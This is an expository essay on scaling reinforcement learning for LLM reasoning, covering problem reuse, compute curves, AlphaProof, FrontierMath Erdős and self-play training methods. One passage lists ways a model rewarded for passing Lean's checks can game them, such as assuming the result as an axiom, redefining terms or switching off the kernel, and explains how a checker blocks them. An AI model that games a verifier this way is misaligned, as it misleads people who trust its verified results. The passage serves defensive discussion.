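Developers have more than one training problem but not an endless supply, so in practice they need to know how often they can reuse each one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, as part of a larger study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using just over 50,000 mathematics problems.

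In the reuse test, 7-billion-parameter models trained for about 100 steps at 512 problems a step, or roughly 51,000 uses of a problem in total. With this total fixed, one run used each problem once, while others repeated smaller sets up to 100 times, keeping the same mix of difficulty. With up to 25 repeats, which leaves about 2,000 different problems, accuracy on 500 unseen problems was not significantly lower than with 51,000. At 100 repeats, which leaves only about 500 problems, the model clearly overfitted.

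This is good evidence that a developer can reuse problems many times, but the runs were very short, with about a hundredth as many steps as R1-Zero's. If 25 repeats is roughly the safe limit in general, a run as long as R1-Zero's at 512 problems a step would need about 200,000 different problems. The experiment did not test long runs, where the limit may well be different.

The result also seems to conflict with the single-problem experiment, where more than 100,000 repeats did not visibly lower test scores. Differences in measurement probably explain much of this. Wang and colleagues started from a model that often failed to give a usable answer, so its benchmark scores could improve a lot just by drawing out abilities it already had. Tan and colleagues compared each small set with a larger one on unseen problems of the same kind, which makes it easier to see how much the lack of variety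 hurts performance.

A developer can also spend extra compute on more attempts per problem. Tan and colleagues varied the number of attempts from 4 to 32 and found that the largest number gave the best accuracy for a given number of different problems. Fewer attempts worked better when compute was scarce. Extra compute can therefore partly replace additional problems, though the experiment did not go beyond 32 attempts.

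Over the whole study, the share of wrong answers fell by a roughly constant proportion each time compute grew tenfold. The fitted formula is

log L = −k log C + E

where L is the share of unseen problems the model gets wrong, C is compute, and k and E depend on the model's size. For the base models, the published values imply that ten times the compute removes about 10% of the errors of the 7-billion-parameter model and about 23% of those of the 72-billion one. So a larger model gets more out of the same problems and the same increase in compute, although the advantage levels off above 32 billion parameters.

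The same formula also fit Llama 3 models, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to Qwen, but Llama learned more slowly. At around 70 billion parameters, ten times the compute removed about 16% of the instruction-tuned Llama's errors, compared with 21% for its Qwen counterpart. Both families were trained on math problems, and Qwen's improvement hardly carried over to programming or science questions. Some of the larger Qwen models got worse at logic puzzles.

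### A curve with a ceiling

Taken literally, this formula has no limit, and enough compute would remove nearly all errors. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained for much longer and saw the gains flatten. Their main run gave a model of 8 billion parameters 7,400 steps on about 52,000 mathematics problems and took 100,000 GPU-hours. In this set-up, adding compute meant going through the same problems again. (The number of passes depends on how one reads the batch size. If it was 2,048 attempts, at 16 per problem, the run made about 18 passes. If it was 2,048 problems, as the paper also puts it, the run made almost 300.)

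They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after using compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The run reaches half its possible gain at C_mid, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute.

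In the longest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, a run makes half its possible gain by the time it has used C_mid, and 98% by ten times that compute, so another tenfold increase would add less than 2%. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645. Over the next 50,000, the measured pass rate followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65. A simple power law fitted to the same early data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

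*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) helps reconcile this with the findings of Tan and colleagues. It fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both matched the observed runs almost perfectly. The flattening usually appears only well beyond the compute used in most published experiments. In mathematics, both curves made reliable predictions up to about twice the compute already used, but they were less reliable for programming and planning. A short run that is still improving steadily therefore gives little indication of where the ceiling is.

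Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on how the model is trained. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of their recipe. Some newer formulas for turning rewards into updates also raised it, as did larger batches and a higher limit on answer length. The higher limit slowed early progress, so a developer who compared the two limits after a short run would have picked the lower one, despite its lower ceiling. Overlapping the generation of attempts with the updates mainly made training faster, and different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference.

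The paper is less consistent about the choice of problems. In one experiment, permanently dropping problems once their pass rate reached 90% raised the ceiling, yet the summary lists such curricula among the choices that mostly affect speed. When Khatri and colleagues removed components from their final recipe one at a time, few removals changed the ceiling much, so the effect of any one choice depends on the others.

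The ceiling also depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, reached a clearly higher ceiling when trained on the same collection. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A better model could therefore still learn from the 52,000 problems after the smaller one had levelled off. Khatri and colleagues did not test adding problems while keeping the model the same. They leave the effect of the amount of training data to future work, so it is unclear how much of the ceiling of 0.65 was due to the problem set.

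### Does the training add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, which would explain a ceiling on the gains from longer training. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models solved more problems when k was large.

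To see how this can happen, suppose the base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model will solve only the first. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but less varied. Singh and colleagues had seen a milder form of this, with the largest gains when the model had only one attempt (k = 1).

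As k grows, a model is more likely to reach the right answer by luck. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would find the answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A base model with very varied output benefits from this. But Yue and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the trained models wrote, and found that the base models could already produce it. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model ways of reasoning that it did not have before.

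*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reports the opposite result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found improvements even on tasks where the base model had failed. The run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, according to Khatri and colleagues, whose own run was much larger. That is about twenty times as many steps as in the reuse experiment. Liu and colleagues also took measures to keep the training stable and the output varied, including periodic resets and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. These measures counteract the narrowing that makes trained models lose their lead at large k.

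The mixture of tasks may matter as much as the length of training. Pre-training text contains a lot of school and competition mathematics, so it has probably covered most of the methods a base model needs for such problems. It covers unusual tasks less well, so further training can add more there. A comparison that changed only the mixture or only the length would settle which matters, but the two papers differ in both.

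The two findings are also easier to reconcile than the titles suggest, because a base model may be capable of a method in principle but would almost never succeed with it in practice. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 59% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown this, and the problem would have been useless for training it.

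That route depends on having easier problems on which the model can practise the steps, and some later replies concern the order of the problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, describing reinforcement learning's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make.

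### What the compute buys

One participant in the online debate about reasoning training had warned of limits similar to those found in these experiments. He argued that nobody knew what happens when a developer trains for too long on the number of tasks that people can feasibly make. If new tasks are hard to generate, he said, the developer has to stop early, at a point that depends on the base model and on the number and quality of the tasks, and it might be impossible to spend $100 million usefully on reinforcement learning.

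No published experiment has cost close to that sum. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, Khatri and colleagues' longest run would have cost $200,000, one five-hundredth of that (their newer chips cost more to rent). But their curve supports the warning for their set-up. The 8-billion-parameter model had almost stopped improving, so spending 500 times as much on the same problems with the same recipe would have improved it very little.

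Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, expects poor returns from reinforcement learning even before a run reaches its ceiling. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, he used OpenAI's charts to compare giving a model more reinforcement learning with letting it reason at greater length when it answers. On the chart for o1, 100 times as much reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart, covering o1 and o3, is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

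Ten times as much reinforcement learning helped about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long. Ord found the same threefold gap between o1 and o3, and again between o3 and GPT-5, although for GPT-5 he had to assume that OpenAI had increased the training tenfold. Earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, about the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, helps as much as a thousandfold increase in reasoning. From these figures, he calculated that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to give a similar improvement.

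These poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was cheap. Like Josh You, Ord expected them to matter more once it cost about as much as pre-training, because doing ten times more of it would then multiply the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point, and Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind. He expected more reinforcement learning to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before it became too expensive.

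His numbers are rough because he read them from a few charts, mostly for one mathematics competition, and the companies do not publish the compute behind them. Converting from pre-training to reasoning adds more uncertainty, and any error in that conversion greatly changes a figure like a millionfold.

One critic also questioned Ord's explanation. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, since it gets only one piece of feedback after thousands of tokens. The critic pointed out that if reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training, it would need more compute at every level, but each further tenfold increase would still help just as much. For the returns per tenfold increase to be worse, the inefficiency has to grow during training. Longer answers could cause this. In R1-Zero's training, answer length grew roughly in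 proportion to the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allowed only about ten times as many steps. Ord accepted that his explanation did not fully fit the pattern, and thought longer answers could account for part of it.

The critic also suggested that the models had been overfitting to too few problems. While reinforcement learning was cheap, laboratories could increase compute much more easily than they could find good tasks, so they probably used more compute than the tasks justified. As compute becomes the larger expense, spending more on tasks makes sense, and the returns should improve. The critic guessed that a 100-fold increase in pre-training would then correspond to a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, well below Ord's figure of 1,000,000-fold.

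Another participant doubted that the exchange rate would determine how much labs spend. Some skills hardly appear in ordinary text, so a model can learn them only by practising in an environment built for them. Reinforcement learning could therefore take up most of a lab's compute even if it remained a poor way to improve general reasoning, as long as someone kept building the environments.

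## AlphaProof: mathematics with a proof checker

Grading with an answer key works only for problems that somebody has already solved, and it lets through bad reasoning that ends in the right number. Formal proof avoids both weaknesses, so it is the most favourable case for Gwern's argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to formal proof.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. The user writes the statement first and then the proof, usually as a series of commands such as "use induction on n". To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the user names their halves a and b, gives a + b as half of the sum, and uses a command that checks the algebra, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean expands the commands into a detailed proof. A small program called the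 kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Most of the definitions and earlier theorems come from Mathlib, a library that mathematicians and programmers have built over years.

Because Lean checks the argument as well as the conclusion, a lucky guess gets no reward, and training almost never rewards an invalid proof. The reader who questioned Gwern had asked how anyone could know the right answer to a problem beyond human ability. With Lean, the developer doesn't need a stored answer, because the kernel checks a proof of an unsolved conjecture the same way it checks a homework exercise.

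A model that earns reward by passing the check may find ways around it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list several in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A submission can assume the desired result as an axiom, or fill a gap with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It can redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivially true, prove a different theorem that looks similar, or switch off the kernel's check. A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, blocks these tricks. It compares the submitted statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation. The user then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment. Epoch AI noted in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be exceedingly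 rare.

### A million problems in translation

People have written very little in Lean compared with ordinary mathematical text, which is a drawback for machine learning. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The company started with about a million problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the problems ranged from middle school to olympiad level and produced about 80 million formal statements. That is about 80 statements per problem on average, so most must be alternative translations or variations of the same questions.

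The translations came without proofs. AlphaProof had to find those itself, in a loop like AlphaZero's:

1. The system takes a formal statement and tries to prove either the statement or its negation.
2. The language model suggests proof steps, and a search explores which sequences of steps lead to a complete proof.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Training on each verified proof or disproof makes the model better at suggesting steps, so it can solve harder statements in the next round.

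Disproofs are important because a machine translator makes mistakes, and many of its statements will be false. A system that could only prove statements would learn nothing from the false ones, but AlphaProof can earn its reward by proving their negations. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which of the 80 million statements are true. (In principle, a statement may be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms, but this should be rare in school mathematics.)

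Compute supplied nearly everything in AlphaProof's training except the original problems. Gemini expanded the set of problems 80-fold, AlphaProof wrote proofs, and Lean checked them. DeepMind trained the system on millions of problems for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

### Practising on variants of one problem

AlphaProof may still be unable to solve a hard olympiad problem after all this training, which leaves it with no successes to learn from. It gets around this by generating variants of the problem and training on them, along with the original, until it finds a full solution. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning because the training happens after the system receives the problem.

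In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) relayed some examples of variants from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might try to prove the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Some of these variants are easy enough to prove, and their proofs may contain a step that the original also needs. The variants thus provide problems that are harder than what the model can already do but easier than the target, which a fixed set of problems often lacks.

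DeepMind published the method in the journal Nature in November 2025. DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting article, puts the number of variants in the hundreds of thousands per target. It reports that training on them solved 15 percentage points more problems than search alone. The variants are new problems that no person wrote, although each set starts from a human problem. (Some later systems invent problems without any human seed.)

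At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two prominent mathematicians graded the solutions by the contest's rules and gave them 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points.

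The systems needed much longer than the contestants, who get two sessions of four and a half hours each. They solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. DeepMind's announcement does not give the number of chips, so the time alone is a poor measure of how much compute a solution took.

Other Lean systems have since done better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists three that solved 11 or all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, and a fourth that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. These systems differ a lot in design, and some rely on strong general-purpose models, so their results do not show how far AlphaProof's own loop would have gone with more compute.

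### Proving the wrong statement

People supplied the original million problems and most of Mathlib, and they translated the olympiad problems into formal language by hand. A mistranslation could have wasted the whole effort, because Lean can check whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended.

Small translation errors can change a problem's meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a translator declares a variable as a natural number where the problem meant an integer, an ordinary identity can become false, or a hard claim can become trivial. A worse mistake is to write contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the model can prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

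How much this hurts training depends on the mistake. A mistranslated statement is usually still a proper mathematical question, and a valid proof of it teaches valid steps, though the model may practise something other than what the developer wanted. But if many statements have contradictory assumptions, the loop will reward the model for looking for contradictions, and the kernel will accept every such proof. According to DAIR.AI's summary, AlphaProof's translator was 60% accurate on the first try. AlphaProof still did very well, so its training evidently worked despite many mistranslations. A mistranslation does much more harm when someone wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true.

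Even careful people make these mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand, reviewed the results, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements that Google DeepMind maintains, had made 511 corrections of this type by October 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, which also found systematic differences between the Lean versions and the originals.

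These figures also suggest that models could help catch such errors, since they found some that human reviewers had missed. People still checked each finding, but they do not have to read the proofs. In one example from *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a theorem about Brownian motion rests on 227 definitions and results, and a tool selected just 14 whose meaning a person should check.

### Five open problems for $220,000

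AlphaProof trained mostly on problems that people could already solve. To supply data beyond that, models have to prove new things. Epoch AI tested whether they can in September 2026 with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones as especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI took the Lean statements for 50 of them from Formal Conjectures and had AI translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

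Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to deliver a proof or disproof that Comparator accepted. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000 per model, so Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 for each problem that Astra solved. (Epoch AI did not yet have Astra's prices and used those of an older model, so the failed attempts really cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but for $405, which did not count.)

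Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many of them with larger budgets. Over all attempts, including the official run, it solved five problems:

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
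| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Graphs that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Two of the five successes were disproofs, including one of Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. A benchmark that accepted only proofs would have excluded both.

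All these attempts cost over $220,000. Astra also made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures and solved none of them. Three of the conjectures are probably at a useful difficulty for training. Astra already solves two others nearly every time, and most of the rest are too hard at these budgets. Epoch AI ran only two to five attempts at each unsolved conjecture, though, so it could easily have missed some that Astra would solve 10% or 20% of the time.

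Finding out would be very expensive. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about four cents per attempt, by DeepSeek's figures. An attempt that runs to Epoch AI's limit of $300 costs nearly 8,000 times as much, and a group of 16 would cost $4,800. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. More compute can produce new verified theorems, but getting a training signal from problems this hard is expensive.

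Requiring a Lean proof also makes success rarer. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the argument in Lean, especially if the argument relies on a result that Mathlib lacks. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages in ordinary language. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive one deep theorem from scratch. Adding such work to a shared library could make later formal proofs cheaper.

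Disputes over meaning also remained. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a Lean agent attempted 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, drawn from seven problems. It unambiguously settled only four of those problems. Another depended on what Erdős had meant by "density", and the agent had settled it under two readings of the word but not a third.

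### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

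*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's notes, roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have Lean proofs and 216 do not. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said that about half the results had not been fully verified.

Lean files do not guarantee that Lean has checked the main theorem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and classed 19 as having a formal version of the main result, but did not compile the files to confirm this. In one family, the files covered only supporting lemmas from four of the nine manuscripts.

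A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in one that also undermined the other two, and revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A faithful Lean version would have exposed the sign error. The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

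*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a more thorough test of eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. The checking tool OSVerify found a substantial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland similarly predicts that most results in the October collection will prove correct or repairable, but that some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of the collection, which has no Lean version.

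The results with Lean proofs are much safer, but a Lean statement may still differ from the written one. One manuscript in the collection requires a two-dimensional shape built from points, edges and triangles. *LeanReviewBench* points out that the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation, so Lean verified a slightly different theorem from the one in the manuscript. *Studying proof data with proof theory* describes a similar complaint about the solution to a Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of the written proof did not match their Lean versions, but left open whether the written proof was right.

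It is also unclear who wrote all the questions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of them, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model went further than AlphaProof, which generated variants of existing problems.

No laboratory appears to have reported training a model on these new results. The documented case of a model learning from its own results is still AlphaProof, which trained largely on its own verified proofs, mostly for questions derived from existing human problems. Epoch AI expects published solutions to enter the training data of later models, which would contaminate the benchmark. It plans to monitor how serious this becomes, and notes that a fair comparison could leave out anything solved before a model's training data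 ends. Gwern sees the same process as the way a successor model improves. As of October 29, no model that Epoch AI had evaluated had a published training cutoff later than June, before any of these problems had been solved, so the benchmark could not yet show any such effect.

A few hundred theorems is a small number compared with AlphaProof's 80 million statements, although the model may have needed many intermediate results for each theorem, and a developer could train on those too. A developer could use Lean alone to check and reward new proofs of the formalized theorems. To reward proofs of the others, it would first have to translate the theorems into Lean or build a judge that can grade proofs in ordinary language.

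## Absolute Zero and its successors: models that write their own problems

AlphaProof built its variants from problems that people had written, whereas Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with none in *Absolute Zero*. They trained a language model to write short Python programs and questions about them, then answer the questions, using a Python interpreter to check its work. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Later projects replaced the interpreter, or gave the model documents or software to write problems about.

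### One model in two roles

The same model acts as a proposer, which writes tasks, and as a solver, which attempts them. Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
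- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees half of the examples and must write a program that also works on the other half, so it can't succeed by listing the answers it has seen.

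In one abduction task, the program keeps a running total of a list of numbers, looks for a total that is larger than an earlier one by a target value, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find a list and a target that would make the program return 1. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures, it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The totals are then 2, 1 and 2, and the third is 1 more than the second, so the program returns the second, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver's answer still counted because it gave the right output.

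The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

With eight attempts per task, the proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. The proposer gets no reward for tasks that the solver always or never solves, since the solver learns little from them. Very hard tasks have a low expected reward because all eight attempts will probably fail. If the solver's true pass rate is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 26%.

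Training updates the model on both roles at once. The system encourages variety by showing the proposer several of its past tasks and prompting it to write a different one.

### Results against human-written problems

The best Absolute Zero model averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best competitor of the same size, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6. But the two began from different versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, one general and one specialised in code. Comparing models with the same starting point gives a more mixed result:

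| Starting model | Training problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General | Self-written | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Code | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code | Self-written | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Curated problems worked better than self-written ones for the general model but worse for the code model. In mathematics alone, the highest score was 45.8, from a model trained on 484,000 curated problems.

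Surprisingly, practising on small programs improved Absolute Zero's general model by 10.9 points in mathematics and its code model by 15.2, while models trained on curated coding problems gained only 0.65 on average. However, many of those models started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had trained to follow requests and which already scored 37.0 in mathematics. Absolute Zero's two models finished only slightly above that. Its general model averaged 46.8 across mathematics and coding, against 46.7 for the instruction-tuned model. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from drawing out abilities that Qwen already had, as in the single-problem and random-reward experiments.

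Llama is a useful check outside the Qwen family because it gained little from random rewards. Zhao and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 16.0 to 19.2 by training it on problems it wrote itself. Training on human-written mathematics problems raised the average to 20.5.

### When the model marks its own answers

An interpreter can supply answers only to questions about programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims for a loop that can handle any question with a short answer. It separately trains two copies of one base model, one to write questions and one to solve them. The solver attempts each question several times, and the system takes its most common answer as correct, so no answers come from outside the models.

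A solver can learn from a vote among its own answers because the most common answer is usually more likely to be correct than a single attempt, as it was for R1-Zero. Training on the vote teaches the solver to give that answer the first time. But if the solver gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, training rewards the wrong answer and makes it more common.

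R-Zero's rule for choosing questions adds to this danger. It rewards the question writer most when about half of the solver's attempts give the most common answer, and on such questions that answer may well be wrong. As the questions get harder, more of the stored answers are likely to be wrong. An interpreter does not have this problem, because it runs difficult programs as reliably as easy ones.

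The loop improved the models at first. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.8 points on general reasoning over three rounds. But *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a competing project from Meta, reports that R-Zero's performance declines after three or four rounds, and that the share of stored answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

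A developer can avoid voting by having a model write a program that checks answers. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords and asked it for eight environments per keyword, each a Python program that generates puzzles at several levels of difficulty and checks the solutions. In one environment, the model has to find the path with the smallest sum across a grid of numbers, from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. On one sample grid, always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives 25, but the best path gives 24. The checking program finds the minimum by working through the grid systematically, so it can mark puzzles that Claude might get wrong if it reasoned in words.

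Claude also reviewed the environments, looking for unclear questions, loopholes and checks that only compared an answer with a stored one. The system then dropped environments whose supposedly harder puzzles were no harder for Claude to solve. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 remained, and they produced 16,000 training problems.

Training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these problems raised its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task, from 65.9 to 75.2, and its score on GSM8K's school word problems from 82.3 to 91.4. The checking programs seem to have mattered a lot. Training with them improved the Big-Bench Hard score by 14% relative to the starting score, compared with 4% for training on answers the model had written. Training on more environments also gave better results when the total number of problems was fixed.

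ReSyn is not a closed loop, because it uses Claude, a much stronger model than the one being trained. People also influenced the topics. Many of the keywords came from showing Claude one problem from each part of Big-Bench Hard, which makes the gain on that benchmark less impressive than the gains in mathematics.

### Problems drawn from documents

SPICE bases its questions on passages from 20,000 web documents. One model acts as both proposer and solver, but only the proposer sees the passage. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and a program compares the solver's answer with the proposer's. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver answers correctly half the time.

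The questions became harder during training. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the proposer at step 50 wrote a question asking for the diameter of the Moon. At step 480, it wrote one about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The question gave the moon's size and distance, stated that the star had the same diameter as the Sun, and asked for the distance to the star. A solver that recalls the Sun's diameter can work this out with ratios, and the answer is close to the Earth–Sun distance stated in the passage.

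Liu and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods themselves, along with a version in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the questions. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. OctoThinker is a family of models built on Llama.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger model writes questions | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
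| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored highest in every comparison, even against training on questions from a much larger model. In a separate experiment on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7. The model still got more than half of its improvement without them.

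### Bugs in real software

Software repositories also give a model outside material to work with, and their tests can check the answers. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta to break and repair real programs:

1. In its first role, the model explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, and introduces a bug by removing code or undoing past changes.
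2. It deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
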